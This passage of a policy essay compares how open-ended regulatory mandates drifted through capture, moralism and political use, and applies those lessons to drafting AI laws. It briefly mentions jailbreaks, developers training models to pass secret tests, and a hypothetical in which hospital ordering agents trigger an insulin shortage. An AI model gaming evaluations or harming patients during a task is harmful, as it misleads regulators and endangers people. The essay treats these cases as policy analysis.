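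Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, and in OpenAI's case Jennings's office says it represents "all of humanity". Humanity cannot instruct or dismiss its lawyer, and its members want different things. A patient waiting for a new drug may benefit from faster AI research, while a customer of a bank that a model could attack may benefit from delay. An attorney general who wants to intervene can therefore nearly always find people whom OpenAI's decision will hurt. If OpenAI's mission were directly enforceable, one attorney general could use it against sexually explicit chatbots and another against a model that criticised the governor. A third might accept whatever OpenAI proposed, since Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies chartered there.

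The duty will probably work as a procedural rule. A court could find out whether directors discussed profits when they decided a safety question, or whether someone withheld information from the committee, but it would struggle to decide whether a release had benefited humanity and would have good reason to leave that to the directors. A board could therefore follow every term and still approve a dangerous model, if it honestly believed the model was safe.

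OpenAI also has to follow the principles of its Charter, a 2018 statement of aims, and one of these is more definite. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. To enforce this promise, an attorney general would have to show which rival fitted the description and how close it was.

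## Why some mandates drifted and others did not

It is too early to tell how officials will use the new AI laws, or whether anyone will enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity. The table compares the older mandates, which have a longer record, and adds the supply chain statutes the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

| Mandate | Original harm | Open wording | Who starts proceedings | Who decides | Heaviest sanction | Direction of drift or misuse |
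|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter revocation | Corporations misusing powers the state gave them | "Abuse of its powers" | Attorney general, usually elected | Courts | Dissolution | Disuse in some states; later signs of political use |
| Broadcast licensing | Interference; control of radio by a few companies | "Public convenience, interest, or necessity" | Broadcaster, by applying for renewal; commission or challenger may object | Federal commission, then appeals courts | Loss of the licence | Some moralism; probable capture over cable; repeated political use |
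| Admission to the bar | Lawyers who cheat clients or mislead courts | "Good moral character" | Applicant | Bar examiners, then state supreme court | Exclusion from the profession | Moralism; political tests in the 1950s; signs of capture |
| North Carolina's dental board | Dangerous work that patients cannot judge | The undefined edge of "dentistry" | Board, after dentists complained | The same board, unless someone sued | Closure of the business; threat of prosecution | Capture |
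| FTC's unfairness power | Harm to honest competitors, later to consumers | "Unfair" acts or practices | Commission | Commission, then appeals courts | Orders against firms; rules for whole industries | Widened from 1964, narrowed in 1980; political use of investigations in 2025 |
| Supply chain statutes | Sabotage of government computer systems | "Subvert", "manipulate" | Department of Defense | The same department, then courts | Exclusion from military contracts | Political use, though two courts disagree |

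Vague wording can't by itself explain why the six mandates turned out differently, since all of them left officials something important to interpret. North Carolina's dentists used their mandate to drive out competitors, while New York's attorneys general hardly used theirs after the sugar case.

### Whether agencies decay with age

The best-known explanation is Bernstein's account of how agencies change as they age, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger about an abuse leads to a new commission, which starts out zealous. The public then loses interest, and the commission deals mainly with the industry. It settles into a routine and ends up protecting the firms it regulates.

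The FCC's restrictions on cable television fit this account, since the commission was about thirty years old when it began protecting local stations from a new competitor. Other cases don't fit, because they happened too early or in the wrong order. The radio commission gave most of the best channels to commercial stations less than two years after Congress created it. Bar examiners turned against immigrants' children as soon as they started screening applicants seriously. The FTC was most ambitious more than sixty years after its founding.

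Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency would not have been strong enough to prevent its creation. He also pointed out that some agencies regulate rival industries. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, and capture theory gives no reason to expect it to favour one over the others. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their full histories and found that they did not necessarily become more captured, more rigid or less popular with age.

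Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, kept part of Bernstein's life-cycle idea but argued that capture can reverse. In his model, politicians make an agency serve a large, unorganised group for as long as the issue affects how its members vote. When politicians lose interest, the industry takes over, and if their interest returns, the agency serves the group again. Weingast tested this with budgets, reasoning that helping scattered consumers costs an agency more than helping an organised industry. His preliminary results fitted the model in four of the five areas he studied, including the FTC. The model also fits the FTC's later history better than Bernstein's life cycle does, because the commission's activity rose and fell several times.

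### Large gains for a few and small losses for many

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that most regulation served the industry from the start. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which provides votes and money in return. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

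Suppose 100 firms serve 10 million customers, and a proposed licensing rule would keep new firms out. Each customer would pay $5 more a year, or $50 million altogether. The firms would gain $40 million of that, or $400,000 each, and the other $10 million would be lost to paperwork and delay.

A customer could easily spend an evening learning about the rule, which is a poor use of time to save $5. At the next election, the candidates will also differ on taxes, schools and much else. The firms have a much stronger reason to act. If each contributes $50,000 to a campaign for the rule, they raise $5 million, and each is still $350,000 ahead after the first year. The customers could match this with 50 cents each, but collecting it from 10 million people would probably cost more than it raised. Some firms may refuse to contribute and hope to benefit anyway, but 100 firms are easier to organise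 than 10 million customers.

The example also shows why an industry may prefer a licence to a subsidy. If the state instead divided $40 million in cash among all firms providing the service, new firms would enter to claim a share. If 300 entered, each firm would get only $100,000. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry.

North Carolina's dentists fit the theory closely. They were few and organised, they earned money from whitening, and each of their customers lost little. The theory also explains why Congress protected Sunkist and Formica in 1980 while it was complaining about the FTC's vagueness. It can also explain why some laws fell into disuse, since states tended to stop prosecuting trusts where large firms had invested the most in plant and equipment.

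Stigler's theory of regulation explains less about Alabama's campaign against the NAACP or Virginia's objection to Bonnie Cord's living arrangements, because no industry stood to gain much from either. It also explains less about ABC's case, where the official was threatening one of the largest companies he regulated. Stigler acknowledged that the state might single out an industry and use it for "alien purposes", but his article is mostly about industries that get the regulation they want.

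Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He tested whether an occupation's size and the share of its members living in large cities could explain when states first licensed it. Across 11 occupations, these two factors explained between 1 and 33 per cent of the variation, and he called the results "not robust". But he also found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Livestock farmers were a well-defined group of customers, which suggests that customers can resist a trade's demands when they are organised and have a lot to lose.

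### Preachers, bootleggers and respectability

The firms Stigler described still need a respectable argument for the rule they want, and Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how they get one. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because drinkers buy from them when the bars are closed. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money to contribute. The two groups don't need to cooperate.

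Yandle was executive director of the FTC when he wrote this, and had earlier been surprised to find that companies sometimes defended costly regulations. His theory fits cases in which people had moral and financial reasons for the same decision. In the 1930s, some lawyers worried about the character of bootleggers' sons and others about an overcrowded bar. North Carolina's dentists could talk about safety while complaining about prices. David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is a version of the theory in which one company both makes the moral argument and stands to gain financially.

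An open-ended mandate makes such alliances easier, because supporters can change their public justification without changing the law. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later article that applies the theory to several administrations, finds that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly with who is in power. But the theory is easy to abuse, because almost any regulation benefits some company and a critic can usually find a bootlegger. Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

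Some moral campaigns have no commercial interest behind them. In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that members of the American temperance movement were partly defending their social standing. Many were native-born Protestants from small towns who saw Catholic immigrants and the cities gaining influence. Prohibition marked the Protestants' way of life as the respectable one even where people went on drinking, so a law that failed to change behaviour might still satisfy its supporters.

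Gusfield's account helps explain why the bar has kept its character test even though examiners turn away too few applicants to protect many clients. If the test serves mainly to assure the public that lawyers are respectable, it can do so without rejecting many applicants. The account also fits the hostility to immigrants' children in the 1920s. It doesn't explain the dental board's letters, nor does it explain Stephen Glass's exclusion, for which there was a better reason. Its weakness is that almost any moral rule raises somebody's standing. Drink also damaged families, and temperance campaigners could care about that as well as about status.

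### Vague laws and officials with many aims

The political scientist Theodore Lowi blamed Congress. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he argued that legislators habitually gave power to agencies without clear standards for using it. An agency with no standard to apply has to bargain over each decision, and the organised groups that take part get most of what they want. Lowi thought this undermined democracy as well as good policy, because voters could no longer tell what the law required or whom to blame for it.

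The FTC's history partly supports Lowi. When the commission could still call a practice unfair for being immoral, its chairman was considering aims well beyond consumer protection. But the commission's activity rose and fell under the injury test too. Charter revocation is harder to explain with Lowi's argument, since attorneys general in Kansas and New York had similar powers and used them very differently.

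In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein anticipated a difficulty with Lowi's later demand for standards. He wrote that a broad policy is a poor guide to individual cases, but a very specific one may apply to few of them. Officials sometimes cannot settle a policy until they have seen several cases.

Economists have since given another reason to worry about vague mandates. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) presents a mathematical model of officials who work hard mainly to build a reputation that will lead to promotion or a better job. In the model, outsiders judge an official's ability by results.

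A radio commissioner whose only task is to reduce interference gets credit when complaints fall, so she has reason to work harder. If she must also promote local news, decent programmes and fair hiring, each result is weaker evidence of her ability, and she has less reason to work hard at any of them. Her incentives are weakest when outsiders don't know which of these aims she is pursuing, which the economists call a "fuzzy" mission. She can then explain a rise in interference by saying she was concentrating on decency.

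The FCC's review of ABC, which expanded from hiring to the public interest in general, had the same problem. However, the model is about officials who do too little, whereas ABC complained about one who did too much. Tirole (2023) describes a closer parallel in *Socially Responsible Agencies*. An agency with limited staff may neglect its main task for a new one, especially if the new task matters to politicians who can affect its leaders' careers.

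Tirole also gives an example in which a wider mission led to a good result. In 2021 the European Commission punished German carmakers under competition law for agreeing not to meet emissions standards, although research suggested that the agreement had benefited car buyers, the people competition law is meant to protect. Tirole thinks the outcome was right but that environmental officials should have enforced the standards. An agency can thus stray from its purpose because nobody else is doing a necessary job, even without moralism, capture or political use.

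The model also predicts that professional training gives an agency a sense of mission. North Carolina's dental board probably had one, since its members shared a training and a code of ethics. But Justice Kennedy worried that professionals can confuse their ethics with their financial interests, and a strong sense of mission does not help the public if the mission is the wrong one.

### Precise laws and hasty diagnoses

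Precise laws can also be captured, which suggests that vague wording is not the main cause. Stigler gives two examples. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The limits were clear, and they protected the railroads. In 1959 the federal government set quotas for imported oil, giving the smallest refineries 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed the difference to the smaller firms' political strength.

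Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, would call neither of these capture. He reserves the word for cases where firms subvert an agency, and separates this from regulation that legislators designed to serve those firms. The distinction matters for drift because a trade that gets its favour written into a statute has to win a vote, and the result is on the public record. North Carolina's dentists needed only to send letters about whitening, without winning a vote.

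In the early republic, officials did not need an open-ended mandate to play favourites or serve their party. Special corporate charters were more definite than most regulatory laws, because each named its beneficiaries and listed their privileges, but they were notorious for favouritism. Lamoreaux and Novak (2017), in *Corporations and American Democracy*, add that politicians changed charters for partisan reasons. A Federalist legislature in Massachusetts altered the membership of Harvard's board of overseers, and its Democratic-Republican successors repealed the change.

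According to *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (Novak, 2014), the problem of private influence is much older than the idea of regulatory capture, which dates only from soon after the Second World War. Americans created regulatory agencies partly to escape private influence over legislatures. If so, it is unfair to compare an agency only with an ideal law, because without the agency the legislature might have granted private interests the same favours.

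Carpenter and Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They write that if neighbours hear a man quarrelling with his father days before the father is murdered, the police should investigate the son, but the quarrel is not enough to convict him. They criticise the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas for inferring intent from effects. Bartel and Thomas found that safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and southern industries, and concluded that larger rivals were using the rules against them. That would explain the pattern, but rules can also hurt small firms without anyone intending it.

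Early radio shows how claims of capture spread. ProMarket says Ronald Coase held that broadcasters had captured the radio commission, and it calls this view mistaken. Carpenter and Moss say that Coase never made this claim, although later writers built on his article to make it. ProMarket adds that other businesses wanted regulation too, including makers of radio sets, who did not want stations to move to wavelengths that existing sets could not receive.

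The same standard weakens two entries in the table, because only the dental board's motives are well documented. The evidence that lawyers used the character test to limit competition comes largely from what they said at conferences and in journals, and nobody has shown how many applicants they kept out for that reason. The case that cable regulation was captured rests mainly on who benefited.

### The conditions for each outcome

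The theories are best treated as explanations of different problems. Moralism was most common when officials could act without showing that anyone had been injured, and when the people they judged were too isolated or unpopular to cause them trouble. A bar applicant in the 1920s was in this position, as was Robert Shuler when he tried to keep his radio licence. Companies that advertised to children could cause the FTC trouble, and they defeated it.

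Capture required people with a financial stake in the decision and customers who each lost too little to object. It was easiest when the people with the stake also made the decision and nobody outside the trade reviewed it. Licensing boards often met all these conditions. The FTC met fewer, because it regulates most of the economy and firms in one industry have little reason to help those in another. Individual industries found it easier to get help from Congress than from the FTC.

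Officials put mandates to political use where they could gain from pleasing a president or voters and had a power they could use before proving anything. Ken Paxton could demand a charity's records and Brendan Carr could call in licences long before a court considered the evidence. Congress is an uncertain check on this because its members have their own interests. Yandle cites a study that found the FTC was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees. *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (Ray 1990) describes how Oren Harris acquired a stake in a broadcasting company while chairing the House subcommittee that oversaw the FCC.

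Capture and political use also differ in how much they depend on publicity. The dentists' letters worked best if nobody outside the trade noticed them. Carr posted his threats online, where the president, other broadcasters and the public could see them. Publicity may therefore embarrass a captured board but help an official who wants credit for attacking an unpopular target.

Mandates fell into disuse when officials had more to lose than to gain by using them. An attorney general who wanted to dissolve a large company had to prove his case in court against well-paid lawyers, sometimes with only one clerk to help him. If he won, employees and creditors might suffer. Charities and clubs were easier targets. Kansas overcame officials' reluctance for decades by requiring county attorneys to prosecute and by collecting fines.

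Officials who kept close to the original purpose usually had to connect their decisions to an identifiable harm and defend that connection to someone they didn't control. New York had to do this in the sugar case, as did the FTC when it challenged International Harvester over its tractors. The tests were imperfect, but they gave the other side something specific to dispute.

### How much six American mandates can prove

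Six mandates are too few to separate these causes, because they differ in almost every column of the table. The dental board had members from the trade, weak outside review and customers with little at stake. Any one of these might have caused capture, or it might have taken all three. The examples also come from one country, with elected attorneys general, strong courts and unusually broad protection for speech, so a European regulator might behave differently under a mandate with the same wording.

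Comparisons are more informative when most other conditions are the same, as in the one between Kansas and New York. The FTC regulated much the same industries with much the same staff before and after it adopted the injury test, but Congress was also threatening its budget, so the test may explain only part of the FTC's restraint. Studies that compare licensing across state borders are more informative still, but they measure wages, prices and employment, not officials' motives.

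A stronger study would start with a random sample of laws containing phrases such as "public interest" or "good character", including obscure ones. Researchers would record every use of each power over several decades, then check whether the conditions described here predicted which mandates drifted. They would still miss threats made in private, but they could compare the notorious mandates with some uneventful ones.

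## Which safeguards have worked, and how they would apply to AI

Legislators writing AI laws now will have to choose safeguards before anyone does such a study. The older mandates provide some evidence about nine safeguards, though often from only a few cases.

### Defining the harm and separating investigator from judge

If a statute defines the harm, an official has to say who was hurt and how, and the accused can dispute it. The best evidence that this helps is the FTC's injury test, under which the commission could no longer call a practice unfair just for being immoral. But the test did not stop the FTC from demanding Media Matters' documents, so a definition works better if it also limits what officials may investigate. A definition also leaves out harms the drafters did not think of. California's SB 53, for example, did not cover the OpenAI hack.

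Officials who have spent months building a case are poor judges of whether it is a good one. Attorneys general who wanted to revoke a charter had to persuade a court, and judges in Delaware and New York refused some of what they asked for. North Carolina's dental board, by contrast, investigated teeth whiteners and then, on its own authority, ordered them to stop. But combining the roles of prosecutor and judge does not always lead to a bad decision. The FTC held both roles when it ruled against the dental board, and two courts upheld its ruling. Separating the roles also takes time, and the delay matters more if a model is already helping people attack hospitals than if a corporation has misused its charter.

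### Reasons, penalties and outside complaints

Published reasons let people compare cases. The judges on Washington's supreme court knew how the bar's character board had decided both Tara Simmons's case and a similar man's, so they could see that the board had treated her worse. The government gave no public reasons for its order against Anthropic's Fable model. The Cato Institute, which opposes licensing AI, argues that even a vetting system created by Congress would be better than such an order, because officials would have to publish their reasoning, tie it to specific risks, and let companies and scientists challenge it.

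Publicity does little to restrain an official who wants attention, such as Brendan Carr of the FCC. Publishing the full test prompts could also give attackers a working jailbreak. An agency could instead publish the type of harm and the test results, and show the prompts only to a judge and to outside experts with security clearance.

Graduated sanctions let officials respond to a small fault with a small penalty. They help most when the law makes officials consider the mild options first. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon partly because the statute required Pete Hegseth to consider milder measures than excluding Anthropic, and he had not seriously done so. Without such a duty, officials can skip the mild options. The FCC normally fines uncooperative companies, but it called in ABC's licences instead. Officials can also threaten small penalties more easily, and rich companies may simply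 pay them. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer subject to its heaviest duties.

Giving outsiders a right to be heard helps when an agency has become too comfortable with the companies it regulates. Black viewers in Jackson used this right to get WLBT's licence taken away after the FCC twice sided with the station. But Democrats used complaints under the fairness doctrine to wear down right-wing broadcasters. A conservative group's complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station was still open well over a year after officials first dismissed it. An AI regulator could ask complainants for evidence of harm at the start, make them disclose any commercial interest, and set itself a deadline for dismissing weak complaints. These conditions would also deter some people who have a good complaint but no lawyer.

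### Seats, expiry dates and courts

Limiting how many board seats regulated firms hold keeps them from outvoting everyone else. North Carolina's dental board, where dentists held most of the seats, is good evidence against giving insiders a majority, but it doesn't prove that outsiders would do better. The FCC reserved no seats for broadcasters and still protected them from cable competition.

Barring people with industry ties also excludes expertise, and AI regulators would quickly feel the loss. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, mention METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its founder and the founder of the research group it grew out of both used to work at OpenAI. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would therefore exclude some of the people best able to test models. Excluding only people who currently work for a developer or own shares in one would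 be more practical.

Expiry dates can work for or against the public, depending on what expires. A station has to satisfy the commission to renew its broadcasting licence, but an agency whose own authority is expiring has to satisfy the legislature. The renewal of the FTC's authority in 1980 gave legislators a chance to correct the agency's excesses, but also gave lobbyists a chance to seek favours for Sunkist and Formica. Compulsory review without expiry is safer but weaker. For example, California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but legislators can ignore its advice.

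Judicial review has the best record of stopping political use of broad mandates. Courts blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences and the FTC's demand to Media Matters. But judges often act late, and some defer to officials so heavily that review does little to restrain them. Alabama kept the NAACP out of the state for eight years, even as the association repeatedly won in the Supreme Court. Informal threats may never reach a judge.

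In her essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Rachel Goodman proposes giving courts more legal grounds for checking the FCC. Congress would list the agency's powers over programmes, state that it has no others, and forbid any action that punishes a viewpoint. People harmed by the agency could sue, and the agency would have to prove that it had obeyed the law. Goodman is not neutral, because her organisation represents former FCC officials who want to end the news distortion policy, but her proposal would fix a weakness in the law. Applied to AI, it would also let a developer with a large legal budget contest every order, including the justified ones.

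### Independence from the president

The 1914 law that created the FTC gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued, and a federal judge reinstated her.

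Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners.

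Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that agencies free of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. The FTC's history supports him on dependence, since Congress forced the agency to retreat in 1980. So does the career of William Humphrey, the commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt fired for opposing the New Deal. The Court's 1935 decision in his case protected commissioners from dismissal, but he was neither a technical expert nor clearly independent of industry. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in a concurring opinion that Humphrey seems to have owed his seat mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to his close connections with lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

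The Kennedy and Nixon White Houses exploited broadcast licensing even though the FCC was an independent agency. Independence still protected commissioners who disagreed with the president, and they could say so from inside the agency. After *Slaughter*, the president can fire an FTC commissioner for objecting to a politically motivated investigation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will. Goodman notes that Carr has already disclaimed independence for the FCC. The Federal Reserve is an exception. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling, issued the same day as *Slaughter*, that the administration had failed to let a Fed governor argue her case. The Court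 upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only monetary policy deserved such treatment and predicted chaos over which other officials a president can now fire.

The ruling makes open-ended mandates more dangerous, because Congress wrote many of them for agencies it expected to be partly independent. Roberts called the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices a "startlingly abstract idea". Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known presidents would control it. Congress can take the power back, but Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any bill that does so, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override them.

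The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use other checks, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or enough votes that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. These rules might leave an agency slow or unable to act. Their effect also depends on whether Congress counts the required votes against all seats or only the members in office. If an agency needs four votes from five seats, a president who fires the two minority members stops it from acting against anyone, including the developer of a dangerous model. If it needs four-fifths of the members in office, he can fire the objectors and the remaining members can still act.

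A federal AI regulator with power to make rules or issue orders would probably answer to the president as well, so Congress would have to restrain it mainly through the wording of its powers and the procedures for using them. The decision does not prevent states from protecting their own officials, because it interprets the part of the US Constitution that created the presidency.

### What precision costs

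Under Kaplow's comparison, a rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply. Suppose a legislature wants to stop developers from releasing models that help people make biological weapons. It could hire experts to write a rule with a definite test and pass mark, or it could ban "unreasonably dangerous" models and let officials and lawyers argue about each one. The costs might look like this:

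| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it | $3 million | $200,000 |
| Applying it to one model | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Total for 10 models | $3.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Total for 100 models | $4 million | $15.2 million |

The rule and the standard cost the same at 20 models. Beyond that the rule is cheaper, and developers can also find out whether they comply before they spend money on a product. But the rule covers only what its drafters foresaw. Suppose there is some chance that a new danger, which officials would have caught under the standard, falls outside the rule and causes $500 million in damage. For 100 models, the rule saves $11.2 million. It is still the better choice if the chance is 1 per cent, because the expected loss is $5 million, but not if the chance is 5 per cent, because the expected loss is then $25 million.

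The example leaves out the cost of misuse, which can also be large. Anthropic told a court that the Pentagon's actions could cost it billions of dollars in one year.

Precise rules for AI are hard to write and may get little use. Only a few companies build frontier models, so each rule applies to only those few. The models change quickly, so the legislature may have to write a new rule before the old one has been used 20 times. Unforeseen harm is also more likely than with most products. Hadfield and Clark point out that the engineers who build a general-purpose model cannot anticipate or test all the ways people will use it.

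A legislature can save money by writing a simpler rule. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A computing threshold such as 10^26 operations is a rule with very little detail. It is easy to check, but it covers some harmless large models and misses dangerous smaller ones.

### Three middle courses

A legislature could name the harm in the statute and let an agency set the technical threshold and revise it as models change. China's regulators have shown that officials can produce such thresholds quickly. Under a 2024 standard, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. These figures are precise, but deciding which questions a model should refuse is a political choice. The legislature should therefore define the harm and leave the agency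 to decide only how to measure it.

Companies can capture a threshold by helping to write the test for it. Hadfield and Clark criticize governments for leaving the details to private standards bodies, whose technical committee members are mostly employees of the companies that will use the standards. The public must pay to read many of these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share them. Under one standard, a business sets its own objectives for AI and manages its risks accordingly.

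An emergency power could let an official suspend a model at once, with the order ending after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The government kept its controls on Fable for 18 days without having to defend them in court. A false alarm could still help a developer's rivals by taking its model off the market for two weeks. The developer might also sign open-ended promises to get the order lifted sooner, as Anthropic did. A statute could forbid a second order on the same facts and limit any settlement to the danger named in the original order.

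Hadfield and Clark propose a third approach, in which governments license private companies to do the regulating. The government would set the required outcome, and each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

They apply the idea to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which testers to license, using the general principle that a tester's approval must justify high confidence that terrorists could not get significant help from the model, even with the latest methods of defeating its safeguards. The experts would judge what "high confidence" meant and gradually add more detailed requirements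 or specific measures.

This could attract money and talent to testing, and a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand developers. But "high confidence" is itself an open-ended term, so the scheme moves much of the discretion to the expert group. The regulators also get their income from the companies they regulate, and a lenient one may win more customers.

Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) acknowledge this risk and give two examples of what happens when governments supervise private checks poorly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and the regulator's underfunded oversight was inadequate before the fatal 737 MAX crashes. Competition may also fail if there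 are only two or three developers to regulate, which is a serious problem for frontier AI. The scheme would be easier to defend if the government assigned testers to developers, though that would give up some of the competition Hadfield and Clark want.

### Redrafting an open-ended clause

Suppose a legislature starts with this clause:

> The Agency may suspend any AI system that is contrary to public safety and welfare.

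An agency with a broad public welfare mandate could suspend a model that gives untrained people real help in making biological weapons. It could also suspend a chatbot that writes lawful sexual content for adults, by calling the content bad for welfare, and a chatbot that criticises the president, by saying that the criticism undermined public order. The developer of the political chatbot would probably win a First Amendment case in the end, but might lose most of its customers first.

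**Step 1: name the harm.**

> The Agency may suspend an AI system that creates a risk of death or serious injury.

The clause still covers the weapons model. To suspend the sexual chatbot, the agency would have to argue, for example, that heavy users become isolated and some may hurt themselves. To suspend the political chatbot, it could claim that criticism of the president leads to violence, as Trump said of Jimmy Kimmel's joke. Both arguments are weak, but the clause requires only "a risk" and no evidence.

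**Step 2: specify how the system causes the harm, and require a test.**

> The Agency may suspend an AI system if a test using published methods shows that the system gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a weapon able to kill more than 50 people, beyond what they could get from other public sources.

The agency could suspend the weapons model if testers found that it helped novices get much further toward making a weapon than a search engine or rival models did. It should publish the method and the pass mark but keep the exact questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Neither chatbot is covered unless it also helps people make weapons. But an official who disliked the political chatbot could use the weapons test as a pretext to demand its developer's documents, while leaving its competitors alone.

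**Step 3: limit whom the agency may investigate.**

> The Agency must test all systems of similar capability in the same way. It may not test, investigate or suspend a system because its output contains lawful opinions or lawful sexual content.

This doesn't protect the weapons model, even if it also writes erotica or criticises the president, because the agency would be acting on the test result. The developers of the two chatbots could now go to court as soon as a selective investigation began. But if the agency suspended them on the basis of a careless or dishonest test, a lawsuit could still take months.

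**Step 4: make the order temporary and reviewable.**

> A suspension ends after 14 days unless a court finds that the test result is sound and that no narrower order would be enough. The Agency must publish its reasons, except for details that would help someone make a weapon.

The agency could stop the weapons model tonight and would have two weeks to prepare its case. The judge might decide that blocking the model's answers about biology was enough. If the agency suspended either chatbot on a false test result, the order would lapse unless officials could defend it in court. Even a two-week suspension would be a serious loss for the political chatbot if it fell just before an election.

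Now suppose several hundred hospitals use copies of another model to order medicines. A short delivery delay leads each copy to order early, the extra orders cause a shortage, and the copies then order even more. Patients at some hospitals go without insulin. No drafter thought of this, and the final clause gives the agency no power to act because nobody is making a weapon. Officials could have intervened under the original clause or the version in step 1. They lost that power in step 2, which replaced the harm with one way of causing it.

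The legislature could add a narrow emergency power for any other immediate danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The agency could order only the mildest measure that would remove the danger, subject to the limits in steps 3 and 4. For the hospitals, the agency might cap the size of each order, since shutting down the system would leave staff to order by hand during a shortage. The emergency power would restore some of the discretion from step 1. An official could again claim that the political chatbot was about to cause a riot, but the ban on punishing lawful opinions would still apply and a judge would see the evidence within two weeks. The power also would not cover dangers that develop slowly or that destroy people's savings without injuring anyone. The legislature would have to pass a new law for those, as the EU did for nudification apps.
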